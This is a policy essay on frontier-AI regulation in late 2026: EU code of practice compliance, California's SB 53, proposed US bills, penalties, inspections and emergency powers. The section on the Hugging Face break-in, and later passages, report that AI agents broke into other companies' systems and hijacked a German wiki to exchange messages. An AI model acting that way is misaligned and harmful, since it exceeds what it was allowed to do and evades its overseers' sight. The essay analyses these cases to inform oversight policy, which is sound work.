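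In August the AI Accountability Lab mostly gave the summaries that did appear a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Under the template, developers are asked to name the websites they have crawled for data, but the lab found that no provider had done so. Companies knew the date and form of the requirement in advance, but evidently did no more than they thought necessary.

Microsoft is a partial exception. It has published summaries of the training data for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models that it released in 2023. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025, so Microsoft was early. However, it had already described much of this data in research papers, so the extra disclosure was probably only a small burden.

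### Signatures, frameworks and staff

By 1 August 2025, the day before the European duties began, 26 companies had signed the code of practice, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Signing was voluntary, but Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

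We can infer little about what a company did later from whether it signed the code. Meta declined to sign but still did some of the work the law required. It has since published training-data summaries for its Muse models, which received the same grades as most of Anthropic's.

The code goes further than SB 53 in asking companies to build safety capacity. Signatories must decide who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks the risks, and give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. But what this requires in practice was still unclear more than a year later. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, focuses on the division of responsibilities because that part most needed clarifying. Developers do not publish comparable figures for their safety staff, so outsiders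 cannot tell whether the code led them to hire anyone.

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all well before California's SB 53 required one. On 19 December 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. OpenAI's account of how its work matched the EU's code, covered by Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, came out just before enforcement began. These documents may describe practices that the companies would have had anyway.

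SB 53 changes what happens when a developer breaks its own promises. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI released its latest models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. Before 2026 this would have been an embarrassment, but now it may be illegal. The law could therefore make frameworks more reliable, though it also gives developers a reason to promise less in the next version.

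### How the first European enforcement treated early preparation

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, who represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative in its earlier supervision and now expected providers to have used the time to prepare.

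Early cooperation seems to have spared some companies a formal demand from the European Commission. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some providers got no safety request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, focusing on those that had published no training-data form or had ignored informal questions.

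The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, give outside testers access, and monitor use after release. The Commission presumably had to ask because it still lacked some developers' answers after the duties had applied for a year. This means there is little public evidence on whether the law led to more outside testing.

The AI Office may struggle to check the answers it gets. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". If developers see that weak summaries and vague answers bring no penalty, they will probably prepare less for the next deadline than they did for the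 first.

### A break-in that the laws largely missed

In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

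OpenAI probably had no duty to report this under either law. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the AI Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market, and that its incident-reporting duty covers only models already released. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, called the state's choice of the narrower law a mistake.

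A company that had prepared exactly what the published rules required could therefore have had well-organised reporting procedures that did not apply to this break-in. In the investment model, publishing a law in advance makes a company's compliance work more likely to fit the rule, but does not make the rule any better suited to the danger. California does require large developers to report on the risks of using models internally, but a quarterly summary of those risks would not have stopped the agent.

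Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, and says that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Despite this dispute, the Commission asked both companies in November for more details, including how they had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies had signed the code, so signing gave them little protection after an incident.

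OpenAI has also sent the Commission an incident report about its agents, which took over a dormant German wiki in the spring, during the year without penalties, and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report, although the Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. If the report arrived after August, incident reporting would be another duty that a company met only once penalties applied.

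In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have concluded that the law was too weak, but it also had commercial reasons to ask. OpenAI was already paying to tighten its own controls, and a stricter law would make competitors pay too. DuPont may have hoped for a similar effect when it supported limits on CFCs.

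### What independent ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute grades developers on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. A panel of experts bases the grades on public documents and companies' survey answers. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind rose from C- to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+ and xAI and Meta stayed at D. The table compares the December grades with the AI Accountability Lab's grades for one recent model from each company.

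| | Overall safety, December 2025 | Training-data summary: transparency | Training-data summary: usefulness | Signed the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C (Fable 5.1) | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ (GPT-6 Astra) | D+ | Yes |
| Google | C | C+ (Gemini 3 Pro) | C | Yes |
| xAI | D | C (Grok 4.5) | C | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | D | C (Muse Spark) | D+ | No |

The companies rank quite differently on the two measures. Anthropic is joint first for safety but ranks below xAI for the usefulness of its training-data summary. A company may take the risk of biological weapons seriously and still not want copyright owners to know what it trained on.

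The training-data grades cover only disclosure. The institute's grades are much broader but still depend partly on disclosure, and outsiders can't easily see how good a company's security is or how much the company spends on it. OpenAI and Google improved in the months after the European duties began and California passed its law. This is consistent with the laws having helped, but fuller answers to the survey could also explain it.

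### What happened when governments postponed or threatened rules

The EU has postponed other parts of the AI Act. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026 (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the EU moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A company that had met the original date would have paid for its preparations 16 to 24 months early. Most governments were late too. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact.

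The postponement did not change the duties for general-purpose models, so it is a poor test of how frontier developers respond to a delay. It also can't explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 lacked proper summaries, because both came out before the Commission formally proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. But some companies had been calling for a pause since that summer, and developers may have hoped for one.

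In the United States, the threat to state laws came from the federal government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes active federal opposition to state rules for frontier AI, alongside growing agreement among the states on requiring safety frameworks. Anthropic published its California compliance framework eight days after President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. This suggests that at least one developer kept preparing, but a document based on existing policies takes little work to finish. Spending on something expensive, such as new security hardware, would be a much better test of whether developers kept preparing.

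Nobody seems to have published data on whether developers slowed their preparations in either case. Some American power plants installed fewer scrubbers while they waited for a court ruling, which suggests that some developers would slow theirs too.

### Other reasons to invest early

Belief in the danger is the best-supported explanation for why developers prepared early. Anthropic published its first framework before any government had passed a law on frontier AI, and doubled its cyber safeguards staff before releasing Fable 5 although no rule required it. But the EU was already debating rules for general-purpose models in 2023, so even the earliest frameworks were written under some threat of regulation. Belief also doesn't explain why companies that describe similar dangers prepare so differently, unless some of them don't believe what they say.

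Customers can demand safety work too. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, argues that SB 53's disclosures give businesses a standard for judging AI suppliers, even though the law puts no duties on those businesses. Pressure from customers probably encourages developers to protect customers' data and document their models. It gives developers less reason to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, because most of the harm would fall on people who aren't customers.

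Liability should matter more after an accident with an identifiable victim. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability. Because California dropped its liability provisions, any pressure on OpenAI from liability comes mainly from older laws. Courts apply these laws without a published standard for AI, so a company can't be sure which precautions would protect it.

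The effects of reputation and staff pressure are hard to separate from those of regulation. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI created a safety and security committee. The committee looks like a response to staff pressure, but SB 1047, which California's senate passed in the same fortnight, may also have contributed. A company can also easily set up such a committee and then ignore it.

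### The voluntary steps of late 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped developing and testing its most advanced models for two weeks and tightened security and monitoring, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The halt came around the time the Commission gained its power to impose fines, and members of Congress were already proposing that developers include a way to shut models down. The accident explains why OpenAI in particular stopped, while the regulatory threat does not, because it applied to every large developer.

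OpenAI later widened its internal monitoring, after outside researchers it had invited to test the system found gaps in it. By October 2026 the monitoring covered all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. European regulators had also begun asking about safety by then, but their known questions on monitoring concerned models already released to the public, so the outside test looks like the more direct cause. Unlike the two-week halt, the monitoring is an ongoing expense that OpenAI could quietly cut back.

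On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, which makes the delay harder to attribute to an accident. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

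Several regulatory threats preceded the announcement. The government had suspended two of Anthropic's models in June, and in November the Commission was asking about the company's safety incidents. Democrats also won both houses of Congress that month, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the surveys that Uuk cites. No known rule required a delay, so the delay counts as early investment, but Anthropic may have hoped that visible restraint would lead to milder laws.

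The delay may do little to slow AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay's value therefore depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the six weeks.

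## Rules that reward early investment in safety

Developers are more likely to spend on safety early if they can predict what a law will require and if preparing for it reduces their penalty. Current proposals only partly meet these conditions, but Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI and can still choose rules that meet both.

### The proposals and where they stand

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Three other House members had published an outline of the SAFE AI Act two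 weeks earlier and have since released a discussion draft. Anthropic has also been showing lawmakers its own draft, which leaked in October.

| | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the models | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill from July, since revised | Independent organisations with a government licence | Imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 or 90 days at a time (July text) |
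| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill | Independent organisations | Before release, by withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican | Government staff inside the companies | Before release if a model seems unacceptably dangerous, and in emergencies |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked proposal | Evaluators that register with the government | Imminent risk above a fixed level of harm |

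Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

None of the three congressional bills now overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Developers' work to comply with California's law would therefore keep its value, though they would also have to watch for new requirements from every other state.

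Britain's proposal is at a much earlier stage. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These principles suggest what future laws might cover, but a developer would have no date or penalty to plan for until governments put the principles into national law. Britain has indicated that its own AI bill should come after the international agreement.

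### Published triggers for intervention

In June 2026, officials and Anthropic disagreed about whether one bypass was dangerous enough to justify withdrawing a model, and no published rule set a threshold. If a statute defined one, developers could test their models against it.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material risk" that a model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The incident must involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct without human oversight, or escape from human control. Help with a weapon counts only if it is not otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic was right that weaker public models could find the same software flaws, the June bypass would probably not have met this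 definition.

Anthropic's draft uses almost the same numbers. Under the draft, the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

These numbers are less precise than they look because they describe harm that hasn't happened yet. The definition doesn't specify how probable the harm must be, so two honest officials could disagree about whether a model with a 1% chance of contributing to a $50 billion disaster poses a material risk of $1 billion in damage. Developers could prepare more easily for a trigger based on a test result, such as whether a model can break into a simulated company network without help.

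But a developer could game such a test by training the model to fail that particular exercise, or by stopping just short of the threshold, which would leave the danger almost unchanged. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing the threshold and keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams.

A list of triggers can also omit the next danger. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face without killing or injuring anyone, so California's reporting rule probably did not apply. The July FRONTIER Act would require developers to report a loss of control whether or not it hurt anyone. A regulator could also have the power to ask questions before any trigger is met, and need a trigger only to stop a model. It could then still ask about dangers the list omits.

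### Penalties that rise in steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate only when a firm does not cooperate. They drew the regulator's responses as a pyramid. Most cases end at the bottom, with advice or a warning. Fines come next, then criminal penalties, and finally the loss of the firm's licence. A firm that starts to comply moves back down. The threat of losing its licence gives a firm a reason to cooperate at the persuasion stage, even if regulators rarely revoke one.

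Warnings and small early fines address two faults of the cycle of tolerance and crackdown. Companies learn what the regulator objects to while they still have time to fix it. A penalty that a company can afford also gives its owners a reason to avoid it, whereas an enormous one may bankrupt the company whether or not they prepared.

Penalties that increase in steps have to rise quickly enough. Suppose a forbidden practice earns a company $10 million a month, and the monthly fine starts at $1 million and doubles each time. The fine doesn't exceed the monthly earnings until the fifth month, and in the first four months the company makes $40 million and pays $15 million. Chinese platforms could treat small fines as a business cost for years because no further penalty followed. A better first step would be to warn the company that any later fine will include whatever it earned from the practice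 after the warning.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) sets a penalty of $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates without registering. The fines rise to as much as $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency rules, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. A month-long breach of the transparency rules could lead to a $30 million fine, compared with California's limit of $1 million per violation. However, the fines depend on the type of offence and how long it lasts, so a first offender and a repeat offender could face the same fine.

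Gradual escalation makes little sense when the first violation could kill thousands of people. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators of catastrophic risks may not be able to climb the enforcement pyramid one step at a time. A regulator would need to start near the top for a few serious breaches, such as releasing a model that had failed a safety test on weapons. The law could list those breaches in advance and leave the lower steps for late reports and incomplete records.

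The pyramid also depends on firms expecting the regulator to keep escalating. Coinbase waited out its regulator until an election changed the policy. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which describes a predecessor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed sharing enforcement with state attorneys general so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure".

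Under the July text, a federal lawsuit pauses a state's lawsuit over the same violations, but the state can carry on if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. This would make it harder for a new president to end a case by dropping it, though a federal settlement or a dismissal that permanently bars the claim might still stop the states.

Having several enforcers also makes it harder to predict what each will demand, so the arrangement works best if they all apply one federal standard.

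### Credit for firms that prepared

A developer that prepares early may guess wrong about the rule. In the simple investment model with a $1,000 million loss, preparation has a 50% chance of fitting the rule, averts 60% of the loss if it does, and is worth $150 million today. Now suppose the regulator also gives credit for serious work that turns out not to fit, and that this credit averts 30% of the loss. Preparation is then worth

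(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) × 500 = $225 million.

If a developer had tested for a danger before any rule required it, the credit could be a smaller fine, extra time to correct a mistake, or permission to keep its model on sale while it fixed the problem. The last of these would have helped Anthropic in June.

The July FRONTIER Act does only a little to reward early investment in safety. Its ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that investigates carefully and reports an honest mistake should therefore avoid a penalty for it, but it gets no general reduction in penalties for having good safeguards.

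Broader legal protection might reward companies for paperwork rather than safety. If publishing a framework and completing an audit were enough to avoid liability, developers would do only those two things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also argues that the other duties in a proposal from OpenAI would have little force unless developers could be sued for severe harms, without a general exemption.

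Credit for early investment in safety can be narrower than immunity. A regulator could reduce a company's fine but leave victims' right to compensation alone, and cancel the reduction if the company had hidden a problem. It could also base the reduction on evidence that the safeguards worked, such as independent testers trying and failing to get past them.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, a regime Hashim and colleagues call ambitious. Liability rewards prevention directly, since a developer with fewer accidents pays less. Developers also don't have to guess which precautions a regulator will like. But liability can't replace checks before release, because a developer could not pay for the worst disasters.

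### Permanent inspectors

Staffing decisions may matter as much as any legal power. Firms have more reason to expect continued enforcement from an agency with permanent staff than from China's travelling inspection teams, which left after a month.

The July FRONTIER Act gives its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. The bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them, so money for people who can examine a frontier model would have to come from elsewhere.

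When rules require approval before release, an understaffed agency does more harm to everyone. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that such a requirement is effective only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release. It adds that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors.

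The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills rely on private assessors. Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer may pay its auditor but may not tie the payment to the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on payment. These rules stop a developer from buying a favourable report, but the developer could still hire a more lenient assessor the next year. If the first assessor had only that client, out of five possible ones, it would lose all its business in this field.

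*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that government should test models first and gradually hand the work over to private testers, because a private market for testing does not yet exist. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which may soon show how quickly such a market can develop. With only weeks to go, developers will probably hire whoever is available.

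The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff also favoured monitors inside companies, though independent ones. Inspectors who share an office with a developer's engineers learn far more than occasional visitors, but they may also come to see problems the company's way or hope for a job there. Boeing's history shows the danger of leaving too much checking to people the manufacturer pays.

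Government salaries would reduce that conflict but not remove it. The agency could also move inspectors between companies every year or two and make them wait before taking a job at one they had inspected. Both measures would make it harder to recruit people whom AI companies can pay much more.

### When inspectors should visit

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when inspectors should arrive on fixed dates and when they should arrive at random. In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes over time. Effort makes high quality more likely, but outsiders can't see that effort. The firm earns more when the public thinks its quality is high, and each inspection reveals its actual quality. The regulator looks for the best inspection policy that keeps the firm working hard all the time.

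When inspection dates are fixed, a firm has more reason to work just before a visit than just after one. Suppose that effort made t years before an inspection is worth e^(−0.5t) times as much as effort made on the day, because the firm discounts later profits and its quality may change in the meantime. With one scheduled visit a year, the value of effort falls to 0.61 right after each visit, then climbs back to 1 by the next.

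If inspections instead arrive at random, at an average rate of m a year, effort is always worth m/(m + 0.5). The regulator can keep that value at 0.61 with about 0.77 inspections a year, 23% fewer than under the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule wastes money by giving the firm more incentive than it needs in the weeks before a visit.

Random visits are less useful for gathering information, because an inspector might return a week after the last visit, when the regulator already knows how good the firm is. If the regulator mainly needs information, for instance to find a hazard before it causes an accident, it should wait until its knowledge is out of date before inspecting again. Varas and colleagues give the example of the scheduled aircraft checks the FAA requires.

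A regulator that needs both should combine the two methods. After each inspection, the firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without visits. When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, with a chance of inspection that stays the same however long they have waited. There is no holiday when only incentives matter, while a regulator for whom incentives are a minor problem inspects every firm as soon as its holiday ends.

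Frontier AI seems to need both random checks and scheduled reviews, with short periods free of inspection. Filters and internal monitoring are easy to tighten before a visit and relax afterwards, so inspectors should check them at random times. Security built into hardware is harder to fake at short notice, so it suits a scheduled review. Each new model makes the regulator's knowledge out of date, so a major release is a good time for a full inspection.

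The July FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to this. Large developers would have an annual audit, and the largest would also have an independent assessor with access to their records at any time.

The result may not carry over exactly to AI. The firm in the model cares about its reputation and pays no fines, and Varas and colleagues expect that direct financial incentives would make scheduled checks more attractive. Customers may also care little about some of what inspectors find, such as whether an AI system could help make a biological weapon. Publishing those findings would then give the developer less incentive than the firm has in the model.

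Random inspections differ from a surprise crackdown because the developer knows the standard and roughly how often inspectors come, even though it doesn't know the date.

### Protected channels for bad news

Regulators often act suddenly because they learn about a problem late. Companies have a reason not to report a weakness if doing so could lead to a shutdown, as the Center for Data Innovation argued after the June order.

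The July FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Reports go into a confidential system, and the Under Secretary must limit access to staff who need the information. But state attorneys general can choose to receive the reports too, and they can sue the developer for penalties, so a developer that reports its own failure may be giving them evidence to use against it.

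Pilots in the United States can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names from the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer from penalties if it quickly reports a newly discovered way to bypass its safeguards.

Some companies might abuse this protection by reporting dangers they had known about for months. The aviation system excludes crimes and accidents, and an AI version could also exclude problems that a developer had already decided to ignore. The regulator would still need the power to order repairs, since the protection would cover only punishment.

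Employees also need protection, because managers may not pass on bad news. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, so an engineer could tell the government about stolen model weights. But it has no similar route for reporting that the company is ignoring its own safety framework.

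### Emergency powers with reasons, limits and review

Any serious proposal needs a way to stop a dangerous model quickly. The July FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and expires after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. Every order must state its basis and what the developer has to do to get it lifted. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

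The time limits alone would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the suspension lasted 18 days. A written statement of the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it would have helped more, because Anthropic's engineers could have started on the required repair at once. Preparation is also worth more to a company that knows a good repair will end the suspension.

Officials might avoid these procedures. Under the July bill, a federal body can restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by using the bill's emergency power, but a future secretary could describe the problem as an export violation. Officials could also ask a company to limit a release without issuing an order. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 after a government request, and the Center for American Progress describes what followed as formalising government approval of frontier releases.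 Companies cannot appeal against such requests, but Congress could require agencies to record and report them, as the July bill already requires for formal orders.

Anthropic's draft puts more weight on preventing the government from misusing its power to block models. The government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

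The main difference is when the court reviews the order. If a model is already helping attackers, holding a week of hearings before suspending it could allow great harm. A wrongful suspension could also do great harm, but a court can shorten it and the company can recover some of its business. This favours letting the government act first, provided the suspension is short and a judge hears the case within days.

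### Scheduled revision of technical standards

AI standards go out of date quickly. If officials leave a standard unchanged until it becomes embarrassing and then replace it suddenly, developers face something close to a crackdown. A fixed timetable for revisions, with a draft published some months before each change, would let developers prepare for the next version.

The July FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the first minimum requirements for safety frameworks and sets no fixed date for revising them. The Under Secretary may raise the computing power and spending thresholds that determine which developers the law covers, but the bill mentions no power to lower them. Congress might therefore have to change the law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

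Regular revision can discourage expensive, long-lasting investments. If security hardware costs $100 million and saves a developer $40 million a year in penalties, it takes two and a half years to pay for itself. A developer that expects a different hardware standard every year may not buy it. Regulators could update tests and filters annually but promise to accept approved hardware for at least three years, unless someone finds a serious flaw.

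Regular revision could also strengthen the ratchet effect, unless developers who already meet the next standard get credit for it.

### The case for discretion

Officials need some freedom to depart from all these rules, because the technology changes faster than legislators can rewrite a law. A statute from 2023 would probably have dealt with chatbots giving bad answers and barely covered agents breaking into other companies. Early rules can also lock in a method that later turns out to be poor. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, says in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that "freezing them in place won't work". Fathom has an interest in making this argument, but the argument is reasonable.

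Published limits also show companies how close they can come to breaking the rules. If the law exempts models that use less than a certain amount of computing power, developers will have a reason to stay just below that amount. Doing so is less attractive if the regulator can also act against dangers the rules don't list.

Zhang credits the Chinese system with being able to change direction quickly. China's antitrust authority finished its Alibaba case in four months, whereas the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in December 2020 and lost almost five years later. If an AI model were spreading dangerous capabilities, a ruling that took five years would come too late. But a system that acts quickly also makes mistakes quickly, and the tutoring companies had no court that could correct one.

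Officials can keep much of this speed while giving up some of their discretion. They most need flexibility in deciding whether a new danger justifies action. Discretion over penalties, over whether to explain an order, and over whether a firm's earlier work counts in its favour protects the public much less, and it is what leaves firms unsure whether preparation will benefit them. ARI makes a similar distinction when it says that many people should contribute to standards but that the consequences of breaking them should not depend on "political whims".

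The SAFE AI Act would introduce these two kinds of power at different speeds. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues object is too long for AI. During those 18 months, developers would be exposed to the power that is hardest to prepare for, without most of the predictable rules. Publishing the draft standards within the first few months would shorten the time developers spend guessing what the rules will be, without requiring anyone to comply sooner.
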